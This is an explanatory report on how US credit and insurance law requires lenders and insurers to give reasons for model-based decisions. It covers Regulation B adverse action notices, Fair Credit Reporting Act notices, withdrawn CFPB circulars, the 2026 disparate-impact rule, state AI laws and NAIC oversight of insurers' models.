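# Explanation requirements for AI predictions in insurance and financial services

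## Why do finance and insurance law ask for reasons at all?

Banks and insurers use statistical models to predict, for example, whether a borrower will repay, what a driver's accidents will cost or whether a claim is fraudulent. They lend, set prices and pay claims partly based on those predictions. Explanation requirements are rules that make firms account for this use of predictions. Some give the customer a right to reasons. Others require the firm to show its supervisor, the public authority that oversees banks or insurers, that it understands its own model. The best-known American rule dates from 1976, long before lenders and insurers made wide use of machine learning. Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating AI in the financial sector*, found that financial institutions increasingly use AI to score borrowers, value collateral and draw on unstructured information, such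 as free text, when they set premiums.

Suppose a woman applies for a car loan. The bank's model estimates her chance of default at 12 per cent, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know what counted against her, whether it is true, and what she could do about it. She is not interested in how the model treats other people.

The bank's validators, who test a model independently of the people who built it, and its board, which answers for the losses, need to know whether the model makes sense across all applicants and whether it will still work next year. The supervisor wants to know that too, and whether the bank's managers could tell if the model went wrong. Jung and Bracke (2019), on the Bank of England's staff blog, compared managers and regulators to people who have seen strange weather and ask how weather works and whether it will stay like this. For a model of mortgage risk, they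 plotted how each borrower's interest rate affected the predicted chance of default. A validator can use such a chart, but the woman with no car loan can do very little with it.

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements, cites advice from the international association of insurance supervisors that auditors and supervisors need fuller technical information than policyholders do. The paper adds that most existing requirements do not make this distinction. *Explaining why the computer says ‘no’*, an article from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, says that how much explanation is enough may depend heavily on the use and on who is asking.

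### From a predicted risk to a refusal

The bank needed more than the 12 per cent prediction to reach its decision to refuse the loan. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) stress in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that declining to lend is not the same as saying that the person will default. A lender typically combines the predicted probability with costs and benefits, then compares the result with a threshold. It may accept a fairly risky borrower if the interest rate is high enough.

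Some invented figures show how much this matters. Let *p* be the probability of default and *r* the interest the bank earns if the borrower repays, and suppose the bank loses 60 cents of every dollar lent to someone who defaults. The expected profit on each dollar is then

(1 − *p*) × *r* − *p* × 0.60.

With *p* at 12 per cent and interest at 7 per cent, the bank expects to lose about one cent per dollar, so it refuses the loan. If interest is 12 per cent, it expects to make a little over three cents per dollar, so it lends. The applicant and the prediction are the same in both cases. If the bank offers only the 7 per cent loan, even a perfect explanation of how the bank arrived at *p* leaves out part of the reason she has no loan.

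An input can also change a prediction without changing the decision. At 7 per cent interest, the loan breaks even when the default probability is about 10.4 per cent. If a late phone bill added one percentage point to the woman's predicted default probability, removing it would lower the prediction to 11 per cent, and the bank would still refuse the loan.

American law has separate rules for explaining a prediction and explaining a decision. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which governs credit files and scores, a lender that used a credit score against someone must explain the prediction by disclosing the key factors that lowered the score. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires reasons for the refusal itself. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule that implements that act, disclosing the score factors does not satisfy this second requirement. *Consumer Financial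 Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer lending, repeats the point. The CFPB withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* list, but the interpretation remains in force.

European data protection law also focuses on decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Supervisors' rules on models mostly concern predictions. When the Basel Committee, which sets global standards for banks, first let banks use their own models to calculate capital, it warned that a "black box" that staff poorly understand gives no confidence in the estimated default probabilities. In insurance, predictions include expected claims costs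 and fraud scores, while decisions include setting a premium or not paying a claim.

### How the American duty began

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 banned lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, but it gave rejected applicants no right to reasons. The Senate banking committee wrote in its report on the 1976 amendments, kept in the White House file *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976), that most lenders told applicants only that they had been rejected. The committee thought lenders saw no point in the effort or possible embarrassment of explaining because no law required them to.

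Representative Leonor Sullivan described applicants who learned that a credit bureau's report had contributed to their rejection, went to the bureau, and found nothing in the file that looked adverse. Her proposal to add a right to reasons to the House bill failed in committee on an 18–18 tie, but the Senate's version included such a right.

The US Congress' *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* (1976) also bar lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin or age, or because an applicant's income comes from public assistance. They entitle anyone who suffers an adverse action to the "specific reasons" for it. An adverse action is a decision against a customer that triggers a legal duty to give notice. In credit it includes a refusal, a revocation or a change to worse terms; in insurance it can be a higher premium. Lenders had complained about the cost of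 writing to everybody, so the senators compromised by letting a lender either send the reasons unprompted or tell the applicant that she can ask for them.

### Four uses for a reason

The senators' first concern was discrimination. They reasoned that a lender who may have to explain a refusal is much less likely to base it on improper grounds. This deterrent works only if the stated reason is the real one. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) make this point about computed explanations in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. If a lender can disclose an innocuous reason for a decision that actually depended on a protected characteristic, they argue, the notice does not deter discrimination. They also observe that the mechanism is aimed chiefly at disparate treatment, or treating a person worse because of a protected characteristic.

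A requirement to give reasons is a much weaker safeguard against discrimination when the model never sees a protected characteristic such as gender. Cickovic and Serafino (2026), in *Explainability in machine learning*, describe the Apple Card affair of 2019, when women appeared to receive lower credit limits than comparable men although gender was not an explicit input. In such a case, every woman could receive a truthful list of reasons, and none of the lists would show the pattern. Finding it requires comparing outcomes across many customers.

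Federal credit rules now put less weight on patterns of that sort. A final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, as the law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a neutral-looking practice could be unlawful because it fell harder on a protected group. The test had been in the regulation since 1977, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change. The rule left the duty to give reasons and the ban on disparate treatment unchanged.

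Reasons also help applicants correct errors. In a memo urging President Ford to sign the bill, the federal Office of Consumer Affairs noted that people already had a right to learn what information a credit bureau held on them. Reasons would make that right more useful, because an applicant would know which entry to check. Lenders could benefit too. Some who gave reasons voluntarily had told the senators that applicants came back with corrected or additional information, which turned a rejection into a profitable loan.

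Reasons also help applicants who want to apply again, even when the lender's data were right. The Senate report's examples of reasons are a short time living in the area, a recent change of job, and too much existing debt. Someone who knows she was denied because of her debts can pay them down before her next application. The committee also expected that giving reasons would educate borrowers generally and increase competition between lenders.

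The remaining use of reasons is to protect the firm and its depositors or policyholders, which would matter even if no customer ever complained. An insurer that cannot explain its pricing model may underprice a class of risks for years without noticing. The insurance supervisors' association links this danger directly to profits and balance sheets. Consumer law can also push firms to understand their models. In the 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that failing to understand their own methods was no defence for failing to give accurate reasons, so they could not lawfully use a model that cannot yield reasons for credit decisions.

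Another argument for requiring reasons is that explanation is good in itself, as a matter of dignity or autonomy. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) discusses this view. The senators of 1976 argued instead from the effects they expected explanations to have, so evidence about those effects could support or weaken their case.

Babic and Cohen (2024) argue that the prevailing ways of explaining machine-learning models often cannot guide a person's plans, reveal the actual reasons for an automated decision, or support moral or legal judgments about it. They conclude that the law should not require explainability unless it can serve these purposes. The objection is serious because Congress had similar purposes for the adverse-action notice. But it applies to methods for explaining complicated models, and a lender could instead use a model that needs no such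 method. Whether that would make predictions much less accurate is an empirical question, and much of the argument depends on the answer.

### Models people can follow, and models they cannot

When Congress wrote the 1976 law, the scorecard was the advanced technology. A scorecard gives points for an applicant's characteristics, adds them up and compares the total with a pass mark. The Senate committee reported that scorecards typically used eight to twelve characteristics. Scores tracked repayment at one large retailer, where about 10 per cent of the money owed by customers who scored 180 to 189 was two to eight months overdue, against about 2 per cent for those who scored 330 or more. Some senators disliked judging an applicant by the records of other people who resembled her, but most thought a carefully built scorecard was fairer than a loan officer's impressions.

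A refusal based on a scorecard is easy to explain, and anyone with the card can check the explanation by hand. If a home owner gets 40 points and a tenant gets 15, an applicant who rents gets 25 fewer points than if she owned her home, whatever her income or age.

With gradient-boosted trees, renting no longer changes every applicant's score by the same number of points. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions (is income above $40,000? any missed payment this year?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds many small trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their results. XGBoost, a popular program for building these models, has become a standard tool in credit scoring, according to IE University's *Rethinking AI in Credit Decision-Making*. In a model of 500 trees, each with up to four questions in a row, the effect of income depends on the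 answers to the other questions and differs from tree to tree.

A neural network is even harder to work through by hand. It passes the inputs through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of what it receives, applies a non-linear function and passes the result on. Training sets the weights, which may number in the thousands or, in the large language models behind chatbots, the billions, and sometimes outnumber the data points used for training. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues consider it impossible to trace a deep network's output conclusively to particular combinations of inputs.

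The bank may have every tree and weight in both models and be able to repeat the calculations exactly, but they are too long and entangled for a person to follow. The FSI paper cites research on cognitive load suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once.

Selbst and Barocas call such models inscrutable. Even a readable model can rest on a statistical relationship that makes no sense to anyone, a separate problem they call nonintuitiveness. Suppose a short scorecard deducted points from people who apply on a Tuesday. An applicant could see exactly how she lost points and would still want to know why Tuesday should matter. A description of the model would not answer that question. Selbst and Barocas argue that answering it requires looking at how the firm developed the model and what choices it made along the way.

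### What officials mean by "explainability"

Explainability has no agreed definition, and those collected in the FSI paper differ in who the explanation is for. US regulators define it as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", without mentioning an audience. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has elsewhere asked whether bank personnel can reasonably understand the system's processes and outcomes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says the people affected should get easily understood information about how an outcome came about. A long technical file could satisfy the Comptroller's wording without giving those people the information the OECD says they should get.

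Sources also differ on how explainability relates to interpretability. The FSI paper defines explainability as the extent to which a human can be given an explanation of a model's output, whether or not anyone can follow the model's inner workings. It uses interpretability for the workings themselves, so an interpretable model is one whose whole calculation a person can follow, such as a scorecard or a short decision tree. The US standards institute NIST uses the terms nearly the other way round, with explainability covering how a system reached a decision and interpretability covering why, and what it means to the user. A compliance officer who meets either term in a rule has to check which definition applies.

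Firms use post-hoc explanations for models that nobody can follow. A separate method computes these explanations by examining the trained model. They can be local, covering one decision such as the refused car loan, or global, covering the model's overall behaviour, as Jung and Bracke's mortgage chart did for one input. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues match local explanations to customers and global ones to developers, validators and regulators.

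Fernández-Loría and colleagues note that an explainable model does not necessarily make its individual decisions explainable. A bank could print its entire scorecard on the back of a refusal letter, and the applicant would still not learn that the bank would have lent her the money at a higher interest rate.

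## What must an American lender tell a person it turns down?

A few sentences of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require a lender to give reasons when it turns someone down. Section 1002.9 of Regulation B sets out the procedure, and an official commentary settles many details the regulation leaves open. The act protects a lender that follows the commentary in good faith, so compliance departments read the commentary almost as closely as the law.

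### Who gets a notice, and when

The lender has 30 days to notify the applicant. The period starts once the lender has all the information it normally considers, according to the CFPB's commentary on notices, *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender must either give its reasons in this first letter or use it to tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them. If she asks, the lender must reply within 30 days of her request.

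Declining to raise a credit limit counts as an adverse action too, but a change of terms for all or nearly all accounts of the same class does not. The duty also applies to some firms that don't lend money themselves. In *Treadway v. Gateway Chevrolet Oldsmobile* (2004), a federal appeals court applied it to a car dealer that had decided on its own not to send a customer's application to any lender.

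A lender does not owe reasons to everyone who fails to get the loan they wanted. It need not send a notice to an applicant who expressly withdraws, or to someone who only asks what terms she might qualify for, whose question counts only as an enquiry. But if the lender looks at her details and tells her it would refuse her because of a past bankruptcy, it has turned down an application and owes her a notice.

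A larger gap concerns loan pricing. If a bank refuses an applicant a car loan at 7 per cent interest but offers the same amount at 12 per cent, and she accepts, Regulation B does not treat the refusal as an adverse action and gives her no right to reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act partly fills this gap. A lender that gives a borrower materially worse terms because of her credit report must generally tell her so or disclose her credit score to her. Neither document has to explain how the lender set her interest rate.

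Business borrowers have weaker rights. A lender that turns down a firm with revenue above $1 million must tell it within a reasonable time, but can do so orally and has to give written reasons only if the firm asks for them.

### What the letter has to contain

The act calls for "specific reasons", and Regulation B requires them to be the principal ones. It is not enough for a lender to write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score, since either statement would be true of nearly everyone it rejects.

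The reasons must also accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the lender used a scoring system, it may cite only factors in that system, and it must include every factor that was a principal reason. These rules apply even when a factor's connection with repayment is unclear, as in the commentary's example of the age of the applicant's car.

Under the commentary, a lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people can guess that the residence was too short. "Number of credit accounts" is harder to interpret, because an applicant could have too many or too few, and one who guesses wrong may open another account and make her position worse. The Senate committee of 1976 hoped that reasons would educate borrowers, but letting lenders leave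 out this detail makes that less likely.

Regulation B sets no number of reasons, but the CFPB considers that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. A lender using a scorecard with ten characteristics can usually follow that advice. A lender using a model with several hundred inputs might turn someone down because thirty of them each counted slightly against her, and then no four inputs would account for most of the result. The lender can group related inputs under one phrase, but the broader the phrase, the less specific the reason. The CFPB's commentary does not settle how broad the phrase can be.

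Many lenders combine a score with other checks, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from the part the applicant failed. If she fails the score, the reasons must come from the scored factors. If she passes it but a loan officer turns her down, they must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used the same facts. If her score falls between the ranges for approval and refusal and an officer then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review. When a single fact, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must name that fact.

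These rules work less well for a lender whose pass mark depends on the loan's interest rate. When an applicant's score is too low, the reasons the lender gives must relate only to the factors scored, so its letter would mention the applicant's debts or late payments but not the interest rate.

### Two ways to choose the reasons

A scorecard shows how many points an applicant earned on each factor, but not which factors were the principal reasons for refusing her. Low points on a factor mean little if everybody earns low points on it. The lender therefore has to compare her with someone, and the commentary accepts two comparison groups. In both cases the lender calculates, for each factor,

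shortfall = average points in the comparison group − the applicant's points,

and reports the factors with the largest shortfalls.

One method compares the applicant with people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. The other uses all applicants, including those the lender rejected. The lender can calculate the averages while developing the system or while using it.

The two methods can give the same person different reasons. Suppose people who barely pass tend to make up for short credit histories with high incomes, while applicants as a whole have longer histories and ordinary incomes. An applicant with a short history and a middling income falls behind the people who barely pass on income, so the first method gives income as the reason. Compared with all applicants, she falls behind on credit history, so the second method gives that reason instead. Both letters would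 be lawful. The first is probably more useful if she plans to apply again, because it describes what separated her from people who barely qualified.

A lender may use any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to either of these. Both methods assume a model that awards points factor by factor, which gradient-boosted trees do not do. A lender using them has to compute a substitute for those points, then argue that the results are similar enough. The staff commentary contains no test for how similar they must be. The Federal Reserve adopted it in 1985, having written Regulation B, which the CFPB took over in 2011.

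### The separate notice about credit reports and scores

If a credit report contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires the lender to give the applicant a further notice. It must name the credit bureau that supplied the report, state that the bureau did not make the decision, and explain that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors she finds.

When the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the key factors. The act limits these factors to four, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about the applicant's credit. The lender must list key factors in order of their effect on the score, whereas Regulation B does not require it to rank principal reasons. Score developers usually supply key factors as reason codes, standard phrases such as "balances too high relative to limits" that each stand for one or more model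 inputs.

A refusal letter can therefore contain a list of key factors that differs from its list of principal reasons. Suppose a bank buys a credit score and feeds it into its own model, together with the applicant's income and the size of the deposit. The key factors explain the credit score, and may all concern card balances and late payments. The principal reason for the refusal may be the small deposit, which the credit bureau knows nothing about. As the previous section explained, the lender cannot give the key factors in place of the principal reasons. It also cannot merely state that it consulted a credit report. If it refused the applicant because the report showed overdue debts, the CFPB requires it to give those debts as the reason.

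Only creditors must give the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's notice, but the Fair Credit Reporting Act's notice requirement applies to anyone who takes adverse action based on a credit report, including landlords, employers and insurers.

### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

Neither act mentions machine learning. In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB allowed no exception for complex models. It pointed out in a footnote that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, that lenders must be able to validate the explanations' accuracy, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. It did not say what validation would be adequate.

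A second circular, 2023-03, dealt with the sample letters in Regulation B, which include a checklist of common reasons for denial. The CFPB (2024) concluded that ticking a box satisfies the law only if the box names an actual principal reason precisely enough. If none fits, the lender must change the form or write its reason under "other" rather than tick the closest match.

The circular's examples involve data that applicants would not expect a lender to use. If an algorithm turns someone down because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be good enough, even if the lender believed that the profession mattered because of its effect on earnings. Similarly, a card issuer that cuts a customer's limit because of where she shops would probably have to say more than "purchasing history", and might need to give the type of shop or the goods she bought. In a 2008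 lawsuit over a similar practice, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had reduced credit lines partly because customers used pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB also connected this demand for precision to the rule that lenders need not explain why a factor matters. An applicant who won't be told why a factor matters has more need to know exactly what it was. This reading is sensible, but the applicant still won't know whether she should change jobs or shop elsewhere.

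On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents. One of its reasons was that it intends to issue guidance only when necessary and when doing so reduces compliance burdens, according to Forvis Mazars' *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, & Advisory Opinions* (2025). The SBA Office of Advocacy, the federal office that represents small businesses in rulemaking, says in *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

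Lenders' duties did not change that day, because the circulars had never been binding. The second was, by its own description, a general statement of policy that imposed no legal requirements on outside parties. Most of its content restated rules that remain in place. The ban on ticking the closest listed factor comes from Appendix C of Regulation B, and the duty to disclose surprising factors comes from the regulation's commentary. Courts also dealt with the problem long before machine learning. In *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), a federal appeals court rejected a lender's reliance on the sample checklist because the stock phrase about insufficient credit references did not identify what had actually counted against the applicant.

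The withdrawal did remove the CFPB's guidance on how those rules apply to particular cases. A lender that rejects someone because of their profession but gives the reason as "insufficient projected income" can now argue that no current guidance forbids that wording. A court would have to compare the phrase with the words "specific" and "accurately describe", and would quite likely reach the same conclusion as the CFPB. The withdrawn footnote on post-hoc explanations is harder to replace, since neither the regulation nor the commentary mentions them. The accuracy requirement still implies that a lender should check its explanation method, but Regulation B doesn't specify how.

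### The 2026 rule on discrimination

The CFPB made its next major change to credit law through formal rulemaking. *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), published on 22 April, removed the effects test, also known as liability for disparate impact. Under the old test, a lender could defend a practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that less harmful means could not meet as well. Regulation B now states that the act does not provide for the test. A lender still may not design or apply a neutral criterion as a proxy intended to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic.

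The CFPB argued that the act, unlike the Fair Housing Act, contains no language about the effects of a lender's conduct. Earlier versions of the regulation had relied instead on congressional reports, including the 1976 Senate report that proposed the right to reasons. That report stated that courts were free to consider the effects of a creditor's practices, but the CFPB gave it less weight than the statute's wording. Opponents reply that the wording supports them. In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026), the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) points out that the act bans discrimination "on the basis of" listed characteristics, and argues that the Supreme Court read similar words in a way that favours the opponents' view in the case that established disparate impact claims in employment.

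The rule amends the sections of Regulation B on discouraging applicants, evaluating applications, special credit programmes and self-testing, and related parts of the commentary, but it does not amend section 1002.9. Under the revised commentary, a lender that turns someone down because she does not qualify for a special credit programme must still notify her under section 1002.9. The CFPB determined that the rule created no new or revised disclosure requirements.

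The notice may matter more in discrimination cases now that a claimant under Regulation B has to show intent. If the notice names an odd factor, the claimant's lawyer can start by checking whether it is a proxy for a protected trait, and a false reason may help show that the lender was hiding its motive.

In a separate rule of 1 May 2026, the CFPB dropped reasons for denial from the data that lenders must report to it about small-business applications, according to the summary in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Lenders must still give the businesses their reasons.

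Two lawsuits challenge the April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) opened the first, in the federal court for the District of Columbia. Its fellow plaintiffs include SolasAI, which sells software that tests algorithms for discrimination. The NCLC reports that the plaintiffs want the court to strike down the rule as contrary to the statute and procedurally defective, but did not ask it to suspend the rule in the meantime. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit, in Boston. It challenges the changes on disparate impact, discouragement and special credit programmes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund.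 A victory in either case could bring back the effects test, but the duty to give reasons would stay as it is.

The rule is also only the CFPB's reading of the act. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision of 2024, courts decide for themselves what a statute means, and it is unclear whether they will agree with the CFPB, according to *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Disparate-impact claims over mortgages remain possible under the Fair Housing Act, and several states allow them for other loans. Lenders are contesting some of those state rules. The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, as reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new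 disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026).

### Who enforces the duty

The CFPB shares enforcement with other federal and state authorities. Only banking regulators have enforcement authority over banks and credit unions with $10 billion or less in assets. The Federal Trade Commission, the Justice Department and state attorneys general can enforce some federal consumer finance laws. A rejected applicant can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, plus legal fees. She is much less likely to be able to sue over a defective credit-reporting notice, because most courts have read the Fair Credit Reporting Act as letting only public officials enforce that requirement.

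Regulation B excuses a notice that is wrong because of an inadvertent mechanical, electronic or clerical error, if the lender had reasonable procedures to prevent such errors and corrects the mistake once it finds out. A software fault that put one customer's reasons in another customer's letter might qualify. The exception would be harder to use for an explanation method that regularly picks the wrong factors, since the lender chose the method and could have tested it.

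State officials can act when federal ones do not. In July 2025, two months after the CFPB withdrew its circulars, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact. It also alleged that one model used the loan default rate at the applicant's college, which put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage, and that an automatic rule had rejected applicants without at least a green card. Finally, the office alleged that Earnest's adverse action notices did not accurately give rejected applicants the principal reasons.

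Besides paying the money, Earnest agreed to adopt written policies for governing its models and to test the models for unfair outcomes. The case shows that a state can pursue faulty notices and discriminatory effects in the same investigation, and Massachusetts did not need a new AI statute to do so. Because the case ended without a judgment, it does not establish how accurate a computed reason must be.

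### What state laws on automated decisions add

In 2024, Colorado passed a statute covering AI systems that play a substantial part in consequential decisions, including decisions about loans. As passed, it required a firm that used such a system to reach an adverse decision to disclose its principal reasons, much as federal law already requires of lenders. The firm also had to disclose how and how much the system had contributed to the decision, what kinds of data it had processed, and where the data came from. Consumers could correct wrong data and appeal the decision, with human review where technically feasible. Federal credit law gives them no right to such an appeal.

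Many lenders would not have had to follow these additions. The 2024 text treated a bank or credit union as compliant if its regulator examined it under rules for such AI systems that were at least as strict and required regular audits for discrimination. Online lenders without a bank charter could not rely on that provision. In 2025 the legislature postponed the start date to 30 June 2026 to continue debating changes, so a lender has to check which text applies on the date of its decision.

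California's privacy agency instead issued regulations under the state's consumer privacy law, completing them in September 2025. Their rules on automated decisions apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in significant decisions, which include lending. A business must give notice before using the technology, let people opt out, subject to exceptions, and explain on request the logic behind the technology's output and how the business used that output in the decision. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with these rules.

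However, people applying for an ordinary car loan or credit card often will not have these rights. California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That Act covers most of what a lender collects about someone borrowing for personal or household purposes. The California law also exempts much of the information regulated by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act does not cover a sole proprietor borrowing for her business, so she may be able to demand an explanation of the model's logic that the same lender could refuse her if she were buying a family car.

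## What must an insurer explain about prices and claims?

If the woman in the earlier examples buys a car, she will have to insure it, and if she crashes, her insurer will have to decide whether to pay. Her premium is based on a forecast, so the insurer may charge her more because similar drivers crash more often. But whether it should pay her claim depends on what happened to her and what her policy covers, so if people with similar injuries usually recover within two weeks, that does not show that she has recovered.

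Under American law, insurers justify their prices mostly to a regulator, but they must give a customer a reason when they refuse her claim.

### Justifying a price to the regulator

In the US, the states regulate most insurance. For car and home cover, they generally require an insurer to file its base premiums, its rating factors and the rules for combining them. The rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. In actuarial terms, a price difference is unfair if it does not reflect a difference in expected costs.

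In a prior-approval state, such as California, the insurer must get the regulator's consent before charging new rates. In a file-and-use state it can charge them once it has filed them, and in a use-and-file state it can charge them first and file shortly afterwards. The regulator can object later, but by then customers may already have paid.

Rate filing suits the generalised linear model (GLM), a standard tool of insurance pricing. In its usual form, a GLM multiplies a base premium by one number for each characteristic. If the base is $900, drivers under 25 have a factor of 1.30 and cars kept in a garage have a factor of 0.90, a young driver with a garage pays

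$900 × 1.30 × 0.90 = $1,053.

When an insurer lists its pricing factors in a table, a regulator can read them and ask for the claims data behind each one. Gradient-boosted trees have no such table, because each factor's effect depends on the others.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators draft common rules, published a white paper in 2020 on how to review predictive models in rate filings. Its suggested questions cover the data, the choice of variables, and the model's performance on data the insurer did not use to build it. The white paper also advises regulators to ask for a "rational explanation" of the variables. This means a plausible account, clear to an educated layperson, of how a variable relates to insurance losses. The insurer need not prove that the variable causes them.

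Regulation B places no comparable duty on lenders. The insurance question is meant to identify relationships that make no sense, which Selbst and Barocas call nonintuitive. It probably works better for finding bizarre variables than wrong ones, since a good actuary can think of a plausible explanation for almost any correlation. It is also harder to apply to tree-based models. An insurer may have a sensible explanation for age and another for mileage, but none for a surcharge that applies only to one combination of age, mileage and postcode.

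A rate filing does little to help a customer understand her own premium. She may be able to look up the filing, but states often let insurers keep details of a model confidential. Even a complete filing would not show her which factors raised her premium the most.

Health insurance is different because federal law lets insurers selling to individuals and small employers vary premiums only by age, tobacco use, location and whether the policy covers a family. These insurers have little use for predictions of each customer's costs when setting premiums, so disputes about health insurers' models mostly concern claims.

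### When credit data raise the premium

Many car and home insurers also use credit data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer to notify a customer if it takes adverse action because of her credit report, and adverse action includes an "increase" in any charge. Insurers disputed whether a first premium could count as an increase, since a new customer has no earlier price for comparison. Trial courts ruled for the insurers Safeco and GEICO, but an appeals court ruled against both, according to WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Decision Regarding Standard for “Willful” Violations of the FCRA*.

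In *Safeco Insurance Company of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a customer's first premium can count as an increase. The appeals court would have required insurers to notify anyone who paid more than the best available rate (Claims Journal, 2007). The Supreme Court instead compared the premium with what the customer would have paid if the insurer had ignored her credit score.

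Suppose an insurer would charge three otherwise identical drivers $1,000 each if it ignored credit. With credit included, it charges them $800, $1,000 and $1,250. Only the third is entitled to a notice. The second pays $200 more than the first because her credit is less good, but she pays no more than she would if the insurer ignored credit. GEICO's customer was in the same position as the second driver, so GEICO did not have to send him a notice. The law firm Bullivant notes that the broader reading, under which such customers would also get notices, would have required "slews of adverse action notices".

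Safeco had broken the law by sending no notices on first policies, but the court found that its misreading of the law was not reckless. Customers can claim fixed damages without proving a loss only if a violation is wilful, which includes reckless violations. At renewal, the comparison is with the previous premium, so a customer whose poor credit costs her an extra $250 every year need not receive a new notice each time.

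The notice duty depends on the insurer's choice of a neutral benchmark, as JD Supra's *The Federal Fair Credit Reporting Act* points out. With a GLM, the insurer can set the credit factor to 1. With gradient-boosted trees, it might put an average score into the model, or train a second model without credit data. The second model may shift some of the effect of credit onto related inputs, such as the customer's history of late premium payments. If these two methods give neutral premiums of $980 and $1,030, a customer who pays $1,000 gets a notice only under the first, and *Safeco* did not address how to choose between them.

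The act's requirement to disclose a credit score and its key factors arguably doesn't cover scores designed to predict insurance claims, because the act defines a credit score as one that lenders use to predict credit behaviour. Many states fill this gap with laws based on a model act by the National Council of Insurance Legislators. Under the model act, the insurer must describe up to four factors that were the primary influences on the adverse action, and "poor credit history" is too general. But the model act also accepts standardised explanations from credit bureaus and other vendors. A customer may therefore receive a stock phrase that accurately describes her credit file but not how much it added to her premium.

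### The NAIC's bulletin and its questions for insurers

The NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI in December 2023. By late 2025, 23 states and Washington, D.C., had adopted it with some variations, according to Fenwick's *Tracking the Evolution of AI Insurance Regulation*. The bulletin expects insurers to have governance, documentation and audit procedures, and regulators enforce it through existing laws on unfair trade and claims practices. How strict an insurer's controls should be depends partly on how far it can explain outcomes to affected consumers, but the bulletin sets no standard for the explanation.

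Fenwick reports that in NAIC surveys, 88 per cent of car insurers and 92 per cent of health insurers used AI or planned to. Nearly a third of the health insurers did not regularly test their models for bias. In 2025 the NAIC drafted the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questionnaires to help regulators examine such practices. It has since renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement.

Twelve states, including California, Florida and Pennsylvania, began piloting the questionnaires in March 2026. Some used them in examinations already planned, while others sent them out separately. Version 5.0, in the papers of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), classes GLMs as machine learning but counts them separately from generative and other models, so a regulator can see at once whether an insurer uses only GLMs. The working group planned two rounds of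 public comment in the autumn, then a vote at the NAIC's fall meeting.

The draft adds a question about how the company ensures explainability in models that make or recommend decisions, but only in the narrative version of the questions about an insurer's AI programme. The alternative checklist covers the transparency of vendors' systems and has no general question about explainability. A separate questionnaire on high-risk models covers their testing, limitations and legal compliance, but not whether the insurer can explain an individual result. The insurer also sets the criteria for "high-risk". PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that regulators want to know whether a company can audit and explain an AI-generated outcome. Under this draft, an examiner would often have to add that question.

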